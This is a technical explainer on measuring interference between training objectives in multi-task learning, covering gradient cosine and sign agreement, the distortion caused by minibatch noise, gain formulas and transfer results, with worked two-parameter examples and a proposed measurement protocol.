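# Measuring interference between training objectives with gradient similarity, task affinity and transfer matrices

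## What is interference between training objectives, and how is it scored?

Multi-task learning trains one neural network on several tasks at once, and interference is the harm that learning one task does to another. A network that learns both to label the objects in a photograph and to estimate their distance may label less accurately than one that learned only to label. Joint training can also help, because when two tasks draw on the same features of the input, the training data for each can improve performance on the other. Nobody has settled which outcome is typical. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022) cite some studies in which jointly trained networks beat separate ones and others that found the opposite, and they suspect that differences in experimental practice explain part of the disagreement.

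Trying every combination of tasks would answer the question for any given set, but the number of combinations grows too fast: five tasks make 31 possible groups, and twenty make over a million. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka, 2026) therefore treats predicting the gains and losses as a separate problem. Developers of large language models face a similar problem when they train a single model to be helpful, harmless and honest. *ForkMerge* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites GPT-4 as a case of harm, because reinforcement learning from human feedback, a late stage of training that uses people's judgements of the model's answers, lowered its results on nearly half of a set of multiple-choice tests. That stage came after the main training rather than alongside it, so the case is similar to joint training but not an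 example of it.

### Losses, gradient steps and shared parameters

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss is a number that measures how badly the network does a task at its current parameter values. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter, and it gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training takes many small steps, called gradient steps, in the opposite direction. Each step subtracts from every parameter its slope multiplied by a small constant called the learning rate.

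The tasks in a multi-task network usually share most of its parameters. Kurin and colleagues describe the standard layout, in which a shared encoder turns the input into an internal representation and a small output layer for each task turns that representation into an answer. Each task updates only its own output layer and the shared encoder, so interference arises in the encoder. To train on all the tasks at once, an engineer takes gradient steps on a weighted sum of the task losses. The gradient of this sum is the weighted sum of the task gradients.

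Two parameters are enough to see how this goes wrong. Suppose a network has only the shared parameters x and y, and two tasks with these losses:

loss A = 0.5 + ½[(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²]

loss B = 0.5 + ½[(x − 1)² + (y + 1)²]

Training starts at (0, 0), where both losses equal 1.5. The gradient of A there is (−1, −1), so one step on A alone, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves to (0.1, 0.1) and lowers A's loss to 1.31. Further steps lead to (1, 1), where A's loss reaches its minimum of 0.5. Training on B alone ends at (1, −1), also with a loss of 0.5.

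Training both tasks together at equal weights gives a different result. Both losses fall as x approaches 1, but A needs y = 1 and B needs y = −1. At the start, the two slopes along y are −1 and +1, so they cancel and y stays at 0 while x climbs to 1. Training settles at (1, 0), where each loss is 1.0, twice what the same task reaches alone. The gradient of the sum is zero there, so more steps would not help. Such a point is called Pareto optimal, which means that no other setting of the parameters lowers one loss without raising another (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022, *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*).

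### Poorer fitting and poorer generalisation

The losses in this example are training losses, which measure how well the network fits the data it trains on. People who use a network care about how it does on new data, which researchers estimate by testing it on examples held back from training. Negative transfer refers to performance on these held-out examples. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, define transfer as a task's performance on unseen samples after joint training minus its performance after solo training, and call it negative when the difference is below zero. Joint training can therefore make a task learn more slowly, or end up fitting its training data less closely, without causing negative transfer.

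One kind of harm can occur without the other. Xin and colleagues trained models to translate from English into French, with about 41 million training examples, and into Romanian, with about 610,000. As they changed the mix of the two languages, the training loss clearly improved for one at the expense of the other. This trade-off disappeared on test data, where one mix, close to 30:70, gave the best results for both languages. They attribute the test results mainly to how far training kept the model from overfitting the small Romanian set, that is, from memorising its peculiarities.

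Mueller and colleagues compared networks at equal training loss. They split a set of clothing images into two halves and made one half the target task. Compared with training alone, training alongside the other half raised test accuracy on the target task, while training alongside the same images with shuffled labels lowered it. Both differences had already appeared when the training loss was more than a thousand times its final value, and they persisted, so failure to finish fitting the data cannot explain them. In four further settings, the jointly trained networks generally finished with a higher training loss than the solo ones, yet some of their tasks did better on held-out data.

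The two-parameter example therefore shows interference in fitting the training data. It contains no held-out data, so it doesn't imply that a network at (1, 0) would generalise worse than one at (1, 1).

### Two formulas for the joint-training gain

To compare tasks whose losses have different units, researchers turn the difference between solo and joint results into a percentage. They do not all divide by the same thing. Azorin, Gallo and colleagues (2023), in *It's a Match!*, divide by the joint loss:

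gain = (solo loss − joint loss) / joint loss

Ayman and colleagues divide by the solo loss:

gain = (solo loss − joint loss) / solo loss

Both studies compute the gain on test data, and both formulas give a positive number when joint training helps, but the numbers can differ greatly in size.

| Joint loss compared with solo loss | Gain, divided by joint loss | Gain, divided by solo loss |
|---|---|---|
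| Half | +100% | +50% |
| Equal | 0% | 0% |
| Double (both tasks in the example) | −50% | −100% |
| Ten times | −90% | −900% |

Dividing the change in loss by the joint loss gives a score that can't fall below −100% but has no upper limit. Dividing by the solo loss instead caps the score at +100% and removes the lower limit. For instance, Azorin and colleagues report that a network detecting edges in images did 78% better when trained with a task that estimates surface orientation. They divide by the joint loss; dividing by the solo loss gives 44%, which is the actual fall in the loss. For a single target task with a fixed solo loss, the choice of formula changes the spacing between partner tasks' scores but not their order. It can, however, change the sign of an average over tasks. If one task's loss halves and another's doubles, the mean gain is +25% by the first formula and −25% by the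 second.

Papers on multi-task training methods commonly express the change from solo to joint training as a percentage of the solo result, then average the percentages over every metric. The sign convention varies. In the survey *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020), a positive average means that joint training did better, while in *NTKMTL* (2025), which proposes a way of balancing tasks, it means that joint training did worse. A single task can dominate the average. In *NTKMTL*'s results on QM9, a set of molecules with eleven properties to predict, training on the plain sum of losses scored 180% worse than solo training. One property's error rose almost tenfold, which accounts for 81 of those 180 percentage points.

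*Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) objects that some tasks are easier to improve in relative terms and that a task with more metrics counts for more in the average. The second problem can determine whether the average shows a gain or a drop. On NYUv2, a benchmark of indoor scenes, *NTKMTL* lists nine metrics for three tasks, and five of them measure surface orientation prediction. Training on the plain sum of losses improved the other two tasks but harmed that one, for an average drop of 5.6% across the nine metrics. If each task is counted once, the same figures give an average gain of about 0.9%.

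### What the solo baseline contributes

Each gain is measured relative to a solo network, so it depends on how large that network is. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2020) trained networks on groups drawn from five vision tasks. The average total loss of their four-task networks was 10.7% worse than that of four solo networks, each as large as the joint one, but 4.9% better than that of four solo networks a quarter of the size, which together used the same amount of computation as the joint network.

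Both comparisons are valid. The equal-compute baseline suits an engineer with a fixed computing budget who must choose between one large network and several small ones. The full-size baseline is needed to tell whether a partner task does harm, because the benefit of a bigger network can otherwise hide the damage. Azorin and colleagues gave their solo networks half the capacity of the joint ones, so their gains mix the partner's influence with the effect of extra capacity. The size of the joint network also affects the result. In *You Only Train Once* (2025), a study of selecting informative variables from biological data, joint training matched or outperformed solo training once the joint network had one more hidden layer.

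Tuning is a less visible source of error. The learning rate and similar settings affect the final loss, so a badly tuned solo network makes joint training look better by comparison. Xin and colleagues simulated the common practice of trying only three widely spaced learning rates. Performance varied six to seven times as much as it did when they reran the best setting with different random seeds, so repeating an experiment with new seeds does not show that a small gain is real. *NTKMTL* reports that, on QM9, a codebase used in several earlier papers lowered the learning rate too quickly, and the networks stopped short of convergence. After the schedule was fixed and the solo networks were retrained, some methods kept roughly their published scores and others improved markedly.

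Standley and colleagues did not search over such settings, and Azorin and colleagues kept their defaults. *Teacher-guided multi-task learning for integrated plasma monitoring on EAST* (2026), which covers software that monitors a fusion experiment, is more careful. It reports between 231 and 400 tuning trials for each of its four solo baselines and uses a separate test set for the comparison. Few studies of task interference are this careful, and gains of a few per cent over an untuned baseline deserve little weight.

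### Weak and strong negative transfer

The weights on the losses can also create or remove harm. Jiang and colleagues distinguish weak from strong negative transfer, based on their image-recognition experiments. Negative transfer is weak if the target task does worse than it would alone at a given weight on the partner task, and strong if it does worse even at the best positive weight. A better weight can remove harm that is only weak, but the only way to remove strong negative transfer by changing the weight is to set it to zero, which drops the partner task. An engineer can't tell which kind is present from a single joint run at equal weights and needs to try a range of weights.

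The two-parameter example falls on the strong side if the same test is applied to fitting instead of held-out results. Let A have weight 1 and B a weight λ. Training then settles at x = 1 and y = (1 − λ)/(1 + λ), and loss A ends at 0.5 + 2λ²/(1 + λ)², which is above the 0.5 that A reaches alone for every positive λ. At λ = 0.1 the harm to A is almost gone, with a final loss of 0.517, but B ends at 2.15, above its starting loss of 1.5. Reweighting moves the harm from one task to the other, and no weight lets both tasks reach the losses they reach alone.

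### Three families of measure, and what to ask of them

Researchers have tried to detect interference in three main ways. Gradient comparisons measure how closely two tasks' gradients on the shared parameters point in the same direction at some point in training. Lookahead scores measure how a trial update for one task alone changes the other task's loss. Transfer matrices record the effect of each partner task on each target task after a network has been fully trained on the pair. Each matrix entry is a measured gain for that pair, and it becomes a prediction only when researchers use it to judge larger groups of tasks or a different network.

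Azorin and colleagues use three tests of how well a score predicts the gain. The strictest uses a correlation coefficient to check whether the score rises and falls in proportion to the true gain. A looser test checks whether the score ranks the possible partners of a target task correctly, and the loosest checks whether it identifies the best one. None of the tests checks whether the score has the same sign as the gain. Suppose three partners would change a task's performance by −30%, −20% and −10%, and their scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The correlation and ranking are perfect, but anyone who takes a positive score to mean a benefit will be wrong about all three partners.

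A useful predictor would have to get the sign of the effect right, rank the partners, and give the size of the effect in the same units as the gain. The last requirement is a problem even for scores that track the gain well. Ayman and colleagues observe that gradient-based scores can be on quite a different scale from the gains they are meant to predict. Their method therefore fits a further statistical model, trained on groups of tasks with measured gains, to convert the scores into predicted gains.

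## What do gradient cosine and sign agreement measure, and what distorts them?

Gradient comparisons are the cheapest of the three families, since they need only each task's gradient at the current parameters, with no trial updates or extra training runs. The basic quantity is the dot product, which multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results:

g_A · g_B = sum over the shared parameters of (slope of loss A × slope of loss B)

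A parameter adds to the total if both tasks push it the same way and subtracts from it if they push it opposite ways. Dividing by the lengths of the two gradients gives the gradient cosine:

cosine = (g_A · g_B) / (|g_A| × |g_B|)

The length |g| is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes.

### The effect of one task's step on the other's loss

The dot product estimates how a step for one task changes the other task's loss. A gradient step for A with learning rate η moves the parameters from θ to θ − η g_A, and a Taylor expansion of B's loss around θ gives:

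loss B after = loss B before − η (g_A · g_B) + ½η² (g_A · H_B g_A) + smaller terms

H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of B's loss, which describes how the loss curves. The curvature term shrinks with the square of the learning rate η, so for a small enough step, B's loss changes by about −η times the dot product of the two gradients. A step for A therefore lowers B's loss if the dot product is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative. Gradient conflict describes only the effect of one short step from one setting of the parameters.

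At the start of the two-parameter example, g_A is (−1, −1) and g_B is (−1, 1). The dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so the cosine is also 0, and to first order neither task affects the other. But a step for A at a learning rate of 0.1 raises B's loss from 1.5 to 1.51, and the increase comes entirely from the curvature term. When joint training reaches (0.5, 0), the dot product is −0.75 and the cosine is −0.6. The first-order rule then predicts that a step for A at the same learning rate will raise B's loss by 0.075, and the actual rise is 0.081.

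### What the cosine leaves out

The cosine divides the dot product by the gradients' lengths, so it doesn't depend on their size. Multiplying loss A by ten multiplies the dot product by ten but doesn't change the cosine. This can be useful, as in *Grad Detect* (2026), a method for detecting fabricated answers from a language model's gradients, which uses the cosine because gradient size fluctuates with the length and vocabulary of the text.

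Cosine can also miss an important imbalance in gradient length. In *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, Rao and Rachuri (2026) studied Janus-Pro, a model that both answers questions about images and generates images. They trained it with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. In the version with 7 billion parameters, the cosine between the two tasks' gradients was almost exactly zero, but the generation gradient was about 14 times as long. Rao and Rachuri attribute most of this gap to output length, since an image takes 576 tokens and a text answer 30 to 100. A step on the plain sum of two such losses points only about 4 degrees away from the generation gradient. If the two perpendicular gradients were equally long, that angle would be 45 degrees, but the cosine between them would still be zero.

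The cosine also ignores curvature, which matters more as steps get longer. At the start of the running example the cosine is 0, but a step for A with a learning rate of 1 reaches A's minimum and raises B's loss from 1.5 to 2.5.

The cosine is symmetric, so A's score with B is the same as B's score with A, but transfer may not be. Azorin and colleagues note from earlier vision experiments that one task can benefit from another without helping it in return. Even where the first-order rule holds exactly, equal absolute changes in loss can differ in relative size. A rise of 0.01 is 10% of a loss of 0.1 but 0.1% of a loss of 10.

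### Origin as a switch for auxiliary losses

An auxiliary loss is an extra objective added only to help a network learn its main one. In *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) proposed using the cosine between the two losses' gradients to decide when to use the auxiliary loss. Their simplest example has one parameter, θ, a main loss of (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss of θ². At θ = −20 both losses fall as θ rises, so the cosine is 1 and the auxiliary loss helps. At θ = 5 the main loss still falls as θ rises but the auxiliary loss grows, so the cosine is −1. Their rule adds the auxiliary gradient when the cosine is zero or more and drops it otherwise.

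Du and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, the rule still brings the main loss to a point where its gradient is zero, but they don't guarantee that it gets there faster. They also point out that a cosine of exactly 1 doesn't show that a second task is useful, because adding a parallel gradient only lengthens the step, as a higher learning rate would.

The rule uses only the sign of the cosine, because minibatches make its size hard to estimate. Even so, in an image-recognition test with dissimilar classes, the rule did not exclude the unhelpful auxiliary task until about step 15,000, and the paper gives noisy cosines as one possible reason. In a gridworld test, the auxiliary loss trained the network to copy a perfect teacher, so the best policy was to follow the teacher everywhere. The cosine rule did worse than simply adding the two losses, which the paper again attributes to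 gradient noise.

### Counting signs

Sign agreement is the fraction of shared parameters that both gradients push in the same direction. At the start of the running example, both tasks push x up, but A pushes y up and B pushes it down, so one of the two signs agrees. Unrelated gradients agree on 50% of signs by chance, so 50% is the neutral value. If the paired slopes follow a two-dimensional bell curve, a cosine of c corresponds to a sign agreement of ½ + arcsin(c)/π, so a cosine of −0.5 corresponds to 33%.

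Sign agreement counts every parameter equally, however small its gradient, so it can differ sharply from cosine. The gradients (−3, −0.1, −0.1) and (−3, 0.1, 0.1) have a cosine of 0.996, but they agree in sign on only one of three parameters. In a large network with many near-zero gradient entries, sign agreement may mostly reflect parameters that hardly affect either loss.

Chen, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Just Pick a Sign*, use a measure that takes size into account. Their sign purity, computed separately at each position in the network, is:

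P = ½ (1 + sum of the task gradients / sum of their absolute values)

P is 1 if every task's gradient is positive, 0 if every one is negative, and 0.5 if the positive and negative gradients sum to zero. Gradients of 3 and 1 give P = 1.0, and gradients of 7 and −3 give P = 0.7. In the running example, P starts at 0 for x, because both slopes are −1, and at 0.5 for y.

Their training method, GradDrop, turns P into a random mask. At each position it keeps only the positive gradients with probability P and only the negative ones otherwise. For gradients of 7 and −3, P is 0.7, so the average update is 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 3 = 4, the same as the plain sum. At (1, 0) in the running example, the sum is zero and ordinary joint training stops, but GradDrop keeps moving y up or down at random because each task's gradient still has size 1. A stricter mask that updated only the parameters on which all tasks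 agree would train x, leave y unchanged and, like joint training, end at (1, 0).

Sign purity (P) depends on the sizes of the gradients as well as on whether their signs agree, so it should be read alongside the gradient lengths. If one task's slope is 14 and the other's is −1, P is 0.93, close to the value for full agreement, even though the slopes have opposite signs.

GradDrop usually acts on the internal representation just before the output layers, not on the weights. Each example has its own representation, so if the tasks use different examples, their gradients can't be compared directly. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each gradient by the sign of the corresponding input and sum over the batch before computing P.

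### Sign conflict in merged models

Signs are also used in model merging, which combines separately fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model without further training. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the original weights from each fine-tuned model's weights to get its weight changes. It keeps the largest 20% or so of each model's changes by magnitude and sets the rest to zero. For each parameter, it then selects the sign with the greater total magnitude across models and averages only the changes with that sign. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) describes the same procedure. *SimMerge* (2026) has a two-model version that processes one weight matrix at a time and, where signs conflict, keeps the entry with the larger magnitude.

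Good evidence shows that signs matter here, at least for large changes. When Yadav and colleagues flipped signs at random among the largest 20% or 30% of changes, performance fell steadily as they flipped more. Flipping signs among the rest had little effect. Taking the signs from a model trained jointly on all eleven tasks raised the merged model's average score from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the joint model's 73.1.

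The evidence that sign conflict reveals a clash between tasks is much weaker. Ten models that different people had fine-tuned on the same task showed about as much sign conflict as models for different tasks. A possible reason is that a large network has many equally good solutions, so separate runs move the same parameter in different directions. Some conflict also arises by chance, and it grows with the number of models. If each model kept a random fifth of its changes, with random signs, 2% of parameters would have conflicting signs across two models and 46% across eleven.

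Task gradients are also taken at the same point, whereas weight changes show where two separate runs ended. The two comparisons happen to match in the running example, since the solo runs end at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and again agree only on x.

### Minibatch noise shrinks the cosine

Computing the gradient over all the training data would be slow, so training uses an estimate from a minibatch, a small random sample of examples. The estimate equals the true gradient plus noise. Let r be the average squared length of the noise divided by the squared length of the true gradient.

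If the noise in the two gradients is independent, it leaves the dot product unchanged on average, because its positive and negative contributions cancel. It does lengthen both gradients, since the expected squared length of A's gradient is (1 + r_A) times the true value. The cosine divides by these inflated lengths, so:

measured cosine ≈ true cosine / √((1 + r_A)(1 + r_B))

When r = 9 for both tasks, the divisor is 10, so a strong conflict with a cosine of −0.5 is measured as −0.05. Larger batches reduce this distortion because r is inversely proportional to batch size.

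| Batch size | r for each task | Divisor | Measured cosine when the true value is −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 10 | −0.05 |
| 10 times larger | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.26 |
| 100 times larger | 0.09 | 1.09 | −0.46 |
| 1,000 times larger | 0.009 | 1.009 | −0.50 |

In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) derive a version of this formula for reinforcement learning. They compare a noisy batch gradient with the true gradient, so the factor √(1 + r) appears once, whereas it appears twice when both gradients are noisy. They also show that, under certain assumptions, the upper limit on r rises in proportion to the number of actions in each attempt at a task. In their control tasks, the measured noise also rose with length. An objective that scores long sequences of actions may therefore show smaller cosines than one that scores short replies, even if the true conflict is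 the same.

Noise can also make gradient cosine rank task pairs in the wrong order. Suppose one pair has a true cosine of −0.5 and r = 9 for both tasks, while another has a true cosine of −0.1 and r = 0.1 for both. The measured cosines will be −0.05 and −0.09, so the pair with the milder conflict will look worse.

### Estimating the noise

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) describes a way to estimate r from gradient lengths at two batch sizes. The expected squared length is the true squared length plus a noise term inversely proportional to batch size. If the squared length averages 10 for batches of 32 and 1.9 for batches of 320, the true squared length is 1 and the noise terms are 9 and 0.9, so r is 9 for batches of 32. When training is spread over several devices, both measurements take almost no extra computation, because each device already computes a small-batch gradient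 before the system averages them. According to the paper, the result depends on the learning rate, so it should come from a well-tuned run.

To avoid this shrinkage, gradients have to be averaged before their cosine is taken. The cosine then approaches the true value, whereas an average of many noisy cosines settles on the shrunken one. *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Learning via Progressive Task-Specific Adaptation* (2025) defines task similarity as the expected cosine between single-example gradients, so more examples would make its scores steadier but would not undo the shrinkage. The same applies to the running average of cosines that Du and colleagues used in their Atari experiments, where each new cosine had a weight of 0.001. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) found that averaging gradients over a batch first changed the cosines, and attributed this to noise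 averaging out.

Some recent studies of language models do average gradients first, but over little data. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) averages only ten minibatches per task, to limit computation. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) averages 20 for a set of emotion-labelling tasks and 30 for a set of general language tasks. If r were 9 for one batch, averaging ten batches would reduce it to 0.9, which would still shrink the measured cosine by almost half. If r were 100, averaging thirty batches would leave it above 3.

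### A same-task ceiling

Comparing gradients from separate batches of the same task shows how much noise remains. Their true cosine is 1, so their measured cosine is about 1/(1 + r). The square root of the product of A's and B's same-task cosines is 1/√((1 + r_A)(1 + r_B)), which is the cosine we would measure between two perfectly aligned tasks at this noise level. Dividing the measured cross-task cosine by this ceiling estimates the true cosine. With r = 9 for both tasks, the ceiling is 0.1, so a measured cosine of −0.05 gives an estimate of −0.5.

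Rao and Rachuri made the same-task comparison but did not use it as a ceiling. They took 200 gradients per task from the 7B model, each computed on a single preference pair. The cosine between tasks averaged −0.0001, with a standard deviation of 0.0029. Successive gradients from the same task had mean cosines of 0.040 for understanding and 0.006 for generation. Because both same-task values are significantly higher, they conclude that the two tasks' gradients are truly perpendicular.

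The ceiling is √(0.040 × 0.006), or about 0.015, so two perfectly aligned tasks would have had a measured cosine of only 0.015, and a true conflict of −0.5 would have measured about −0.008. The average over 200 pairs has a standard error of about 0.0002, small enough to rule out a conflict that strong. Allowing for uncertainty in the ceiling, the true cosine probably lies within about 0.1 of zero. The conclusion holds up, but a measured cosine of −0.0001 alone would not have justified it.

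Their 1B model, by contrast, had a mean cosine of −0.003, and 79.8% of its 200 values were negative, whereas chance would almost always give between 43% and 57%. They call this weak opposition. If the 1B model had the same ceiling as the 7B model, −0.003 would correspond to a true cosine of about −0.2.

Averaging each task's 200 gradients before comparing the two tasks would have given a much clearer measurement. The same-task cosines imply that r was about 24 for understanding and 166 for generation. Averaging would have cut r to 0.12 and 0.83, respectively, and raised the ceiling from 0.015 to about 0.7.

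### High dimensions and the null

The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For a network with a million parameters, that is 0.001, so a measured cosine of −0.05 looks like certain evidence of conflict.

That calculation assumes that noise spreads evenly over all million dimensions. If nine-tenths of the noise energy in both gradients instead lies in the same 100 directions, the standard deviation is about 0.09, and a cosine of −0.05 could easily be noise. The sign of the cosine is likewise reliable only when the shrunken value is large compared with its standard deviation.

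The Janus-Pro results suggest that real gradients concentrate in this way. Rao and Rachuri measured them on adapters, small trainable matrices added to the frozen model, which have roughly 100 million parameters at their settings. Cosines between random directions in that many dimensions would have a spread of about 0.0001. The cross-task cosines had a spread of 0.0029, about thirty times as large, which is what random directions in about 120,000 dimensions would give. Same-task cosines varied far more, with spreads of 0.033 for generation and 0.061 for understanding.

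The null distribution, the range of values to expect if the tasks are unrelated, should therefore come from the gradients themselves. One way is to compute the dot product of A's average gradient with each of many separate batch gradients for B. If B has no consistent effect along A's gradient, each dot product is as likely to be positive as negative. Randomly flipping their signs and taking the mean, thousands of times, shows how large the mean could be by chance. Twenty batches allow over a million combinations of signs. Because the test uses the real gradients, it accounts for any concentration in their noise.

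Du and colleagues address a related worry, that high dimensions push every cosine towards zero. In their simulation, this happened for unrelated random vectors but not for two noisy copies of the same vector. They conclude that the noise cancels and does not affect the estimate, but it cancels only in the dot product and still increases the vectors' norms. If the noise is as strong as the signal, two noisy copies of the same vector have a cosine of about 0.5 in any high-dimensional space.

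### Shared batches

The noise formula assumes that each task has its own examples. In vision benchmarks one image often carries labels for several tasks, and Azorin and colleagues compute both gradients on the same batch. An unusual batch then shifts both gradients at once, so their noise is related. If q is the average cosine between the two noise vectors, the formula becomes:

measured cosine ≈ (true cosine + q√(r_A r_B)) / √((1 + r_A)(1 + r_B))

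Take a true cosine of −0.5 again, with r = 9 for both tasks and q = 0.2. The measured value is (−0.5 + 1.8) / 10 = +0.13, so a strong conflict appears as mild agreement. A larger batch reduces the error, and separate batches remove it. During joint training, the shared-batch value does indicate whether a step for A lowers B's loss on those particular examples, but it is a poor guide to the loss on new data.

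*GradientSpace* (2025) compared 500 pairs of texts in Llama 2-7B and found that the similarity of their internal representations poorly predicted the cosine between their gradients, so engineers can't compare datasets instead of computing gradients.

### The choice of layers

Only shared parameters belong in the comparison. A task's own output layer adds to the length of that task's gradient but nothing to the dot product, so including it moves the cosine toward zero. If output layers account for half of each gradient's squared length, the cosine is halved.

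A single cosine over all the shared layers gives most weight to the layers with the longest gradients. Suppose both gradients have length 10 in one layer, with a cosine of +0.2, and length 1 in another, with a cosine of −0.8. The overall cosine is +0.19, while the plain average of the two layers is −0.3. Azorin and colleagues take one cosine over the whole shared network, while Du and colleagues averaged over layers in their Atari experiments, citing technical reasons. Reporting a separate cosine for each layer avoids having to choose between the two methods. Rao and Rachuri checked all 30 layers of their model and found cosines near zero at every depth, so in their case opposite effects in different layers were not cancelling out in the overall cosine.

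In large models the gradients often come from adapters, because a full gradient for 7 billion parameters takes 28 gigabytes at standard precision. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* attaches the smallest possible adapter, of rank 1, and trains each task's output layer for 200 steps before measuring anything. This saves memory, but it tests only the directions in which the adapter can move the model. Two tasks could conflict in the full weights but show little conflict in the adapter's gradients. The measurement is most relevant when engineers will later train the same kind of adapter.

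### Averages over training

The cosine changes during training. In the running example, it starts at 0 and falls towards −1 as the network approaches (1, 0), where A's gradient is (0, −1) and B's is (0, 1). Training on the sum of the losses with a learning rate of 0.1 gives an average cosine of −0.64 over the first ten points and −0.96 over the first hundred. The tasks are the same in both cases, but the second average has a larger share of its points near (1, 0).

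Azorin and colleagues average the cosine over all training epochs (passes through the data). This average depends on how long training lasts and can mix early cooperation with late conflict. Measuring the cosine at several fixed points in training separates the two, but noise makes those values harder to compare. As a task nears its minimum, its true gradient shrinks, and if the noise stays the same size, r rises. A measured cosine that drifts towards zero late in training may therefore mean that the conflict is fading or only that the gradient is shrinking relative to the noise, so the same-task ceiling has to be measured again at each point.

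### Optimisers that rescale the gradient

The first-order rule assumes that the network steps along the raw gradient. Most large models train with optimisers such as Adam, which divides each parameter's slope by a running estimate of its typical size and carries over part of earlier steps. The effect on B then depends on the dot product of B's gradient with A's actual step.

The gradient cosine can be positive even when an Adam step for one task raises the other's loss. Let tasks A and B have gradients g_A = (10, 0.1) and g_B = (1, −5). Their dot product is 9.5 and their cosine is +0.19, so a plain gradient step for A would lower B's loss. Adam's first step has nearly the same size for every parameter, so its direction for A is (1, 1). The dot product of that direction with g_B is 1 − 5 = −4, so the step raises B's loss. The effect is also asymmetric. Adam's first step for B has direction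 (1, −1), whose dot product with g_A is 9.9, so it lowers A's loss.

Wei and colleagues note that the cosine ranks plain gradient steps of equal length, to first order, but not steps that an optimiser has rescaled parameter by parameter. They add that AdamW, a variant of Adam, and the optimiser Muon make step size largely independent of gradient size. This does not correct the imbalance in Janus-Pro, because in joint training the optimiser rescales the combined gradient, which the longer gradient already dominates. Du and colleagues warn that switching a task on and off could disturb the running estimates that Adam relies on, though they did not observe this.

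### A measurement protocol

No single study among those above takes all of these precautions, but together they suggest a workable procedure.

1. Choose several points in training and measure at each. Use only the shared parameters and turn off dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of the network and so adds noise.
2. Draw separate examples for A and B and compute many batch gradients for each, preferably a hundred or more. Split each task's gradients at random into two halves and average within each half.
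3. Compute the cosine between a half of A and a half of B. Then compute the cosine between the two halves of A and between the two halves of B, which together give the ceiling for this amount of data. Repeat with new splits and average the results.
4. Report the raw cosine, the ceiling and their ratio, along with both gradient lengths. A raw value of −0.05 means something very different under a ceiling of 0.1 than under one of 0.9.
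5. Build the null by flipping signs at random, as described above. For sign agreement, the same flips give the chance level, which need not be exactly 50%.
6. Get an interval for the ratio by redrawing batches with replacement and recomputing everything. Redraw within each half, because a batch that lands in both halves would raise the ceiling artificially.
7. Repeat the calculation for each layer, and add the dot product of each task's actual optimiser step with the other task's gradient.

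The cosines in steps 2 to 6 need only the dot products between pairs of batch gradients, so for a whole-network cosine an engineer can store a table of a few tens of thousands of numbers and discard the gradients. If the interval for the ceiling includes zero, there is too little data to tell whether the tasks conflict, and a near-zero cosine is not evidence that they are independent. The engineer then needs more batches.

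## Does gradient conflict predict negative transfer?

The gradient cosine describes a single short training step, while negative transfer is measured on held-out data after training ends. Many training methods assume that gradient conflict causes negative transfer, and several studies have tested this by comparing cosines with measured gains. Most found little connection, but one found a fairly strong link on molecular data, and its set-up gives some idea of when the cosine might be useful.

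### Single steps on DomainNet

Jiang and colleagues used a ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, pre-trained on ImageNet photos. Their data came from DomainNet, which shows the same kinds of object in six styles, including paintings and quick drawings. They took either paintings or quick drawings as the target task and pooled the other styles into a single partner task. From the same mid-training parameters, they took one gradient step on the target loss plus λ times the partner loss, for each of several values of λ. They compared the cosine between the target and partner gradients with the gain on validation data.

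Gradient conflict and negative transfer were not strongly related, and negative transfer could even be worse when the gradients agreed closely. The choice of λ had a large effect on the gain.

They repeated the test with weight decay in place of the partner task. Weight decay is a standard penalty on the squared size of the parameters, used to reduce overfitting. Its gradient is proportional to the parameters, so it conflicts with the target task wherever larger parameters would lower the target loss. The pattern was similar, and steps with conflicting gradients could still improve validation performance.

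Each point in these plots is one step from the middle of training. Over a small enough step, a conflicting partner must slow the fall in the target's training loss, so the weak link must come from the difference between training and validation performance, from noise, or from steps too long for the first-order rule. Noise is plausible because one step changes validation performance very little, and later in the paper Jiang and colleagues reject single-step estimates for choosing λ because they are too noisy. Their experiment is good evidence that conflict need not do harm, but it can't measure the cumulative effect of thousands of conflicting steps.

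### Full training runs on CIFAR-100

Mueller and colleagues ran the longer test on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They divided it into 20 tasks of five classes each; one task, for example, was to tell apart kinds of fish. For each of three target tasks, they added randomly chosen partners to make sets of 2, 5, 10 and 20 tasks, and trained a network on each set. At every epoch they measured the cosine between the target's gradient and the combined gradient of all tasks in the set. They averaged this cosine over 200 batches, which makes it less variable but doesn't remove the shrinkage caused by minibatch noise.

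Lower cosines coincided with three signs of difficult optimisation. The networks ended in sharper minima, where a small change to the parameters raises the training loss more. Gradients varied more from example to example, and Fisher information, which here measures the typical size of the gradient, rose more steeply early in training. Earlier research had linked all three to poor generalisation in networks trained on one task.

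However, the cosine had almost no correlation with test accuracy on the target task. For the fish task, the partners with the lowest cosine produced the highest accuracy, even though the network trained with them scored worst on all three signs of difficulty.

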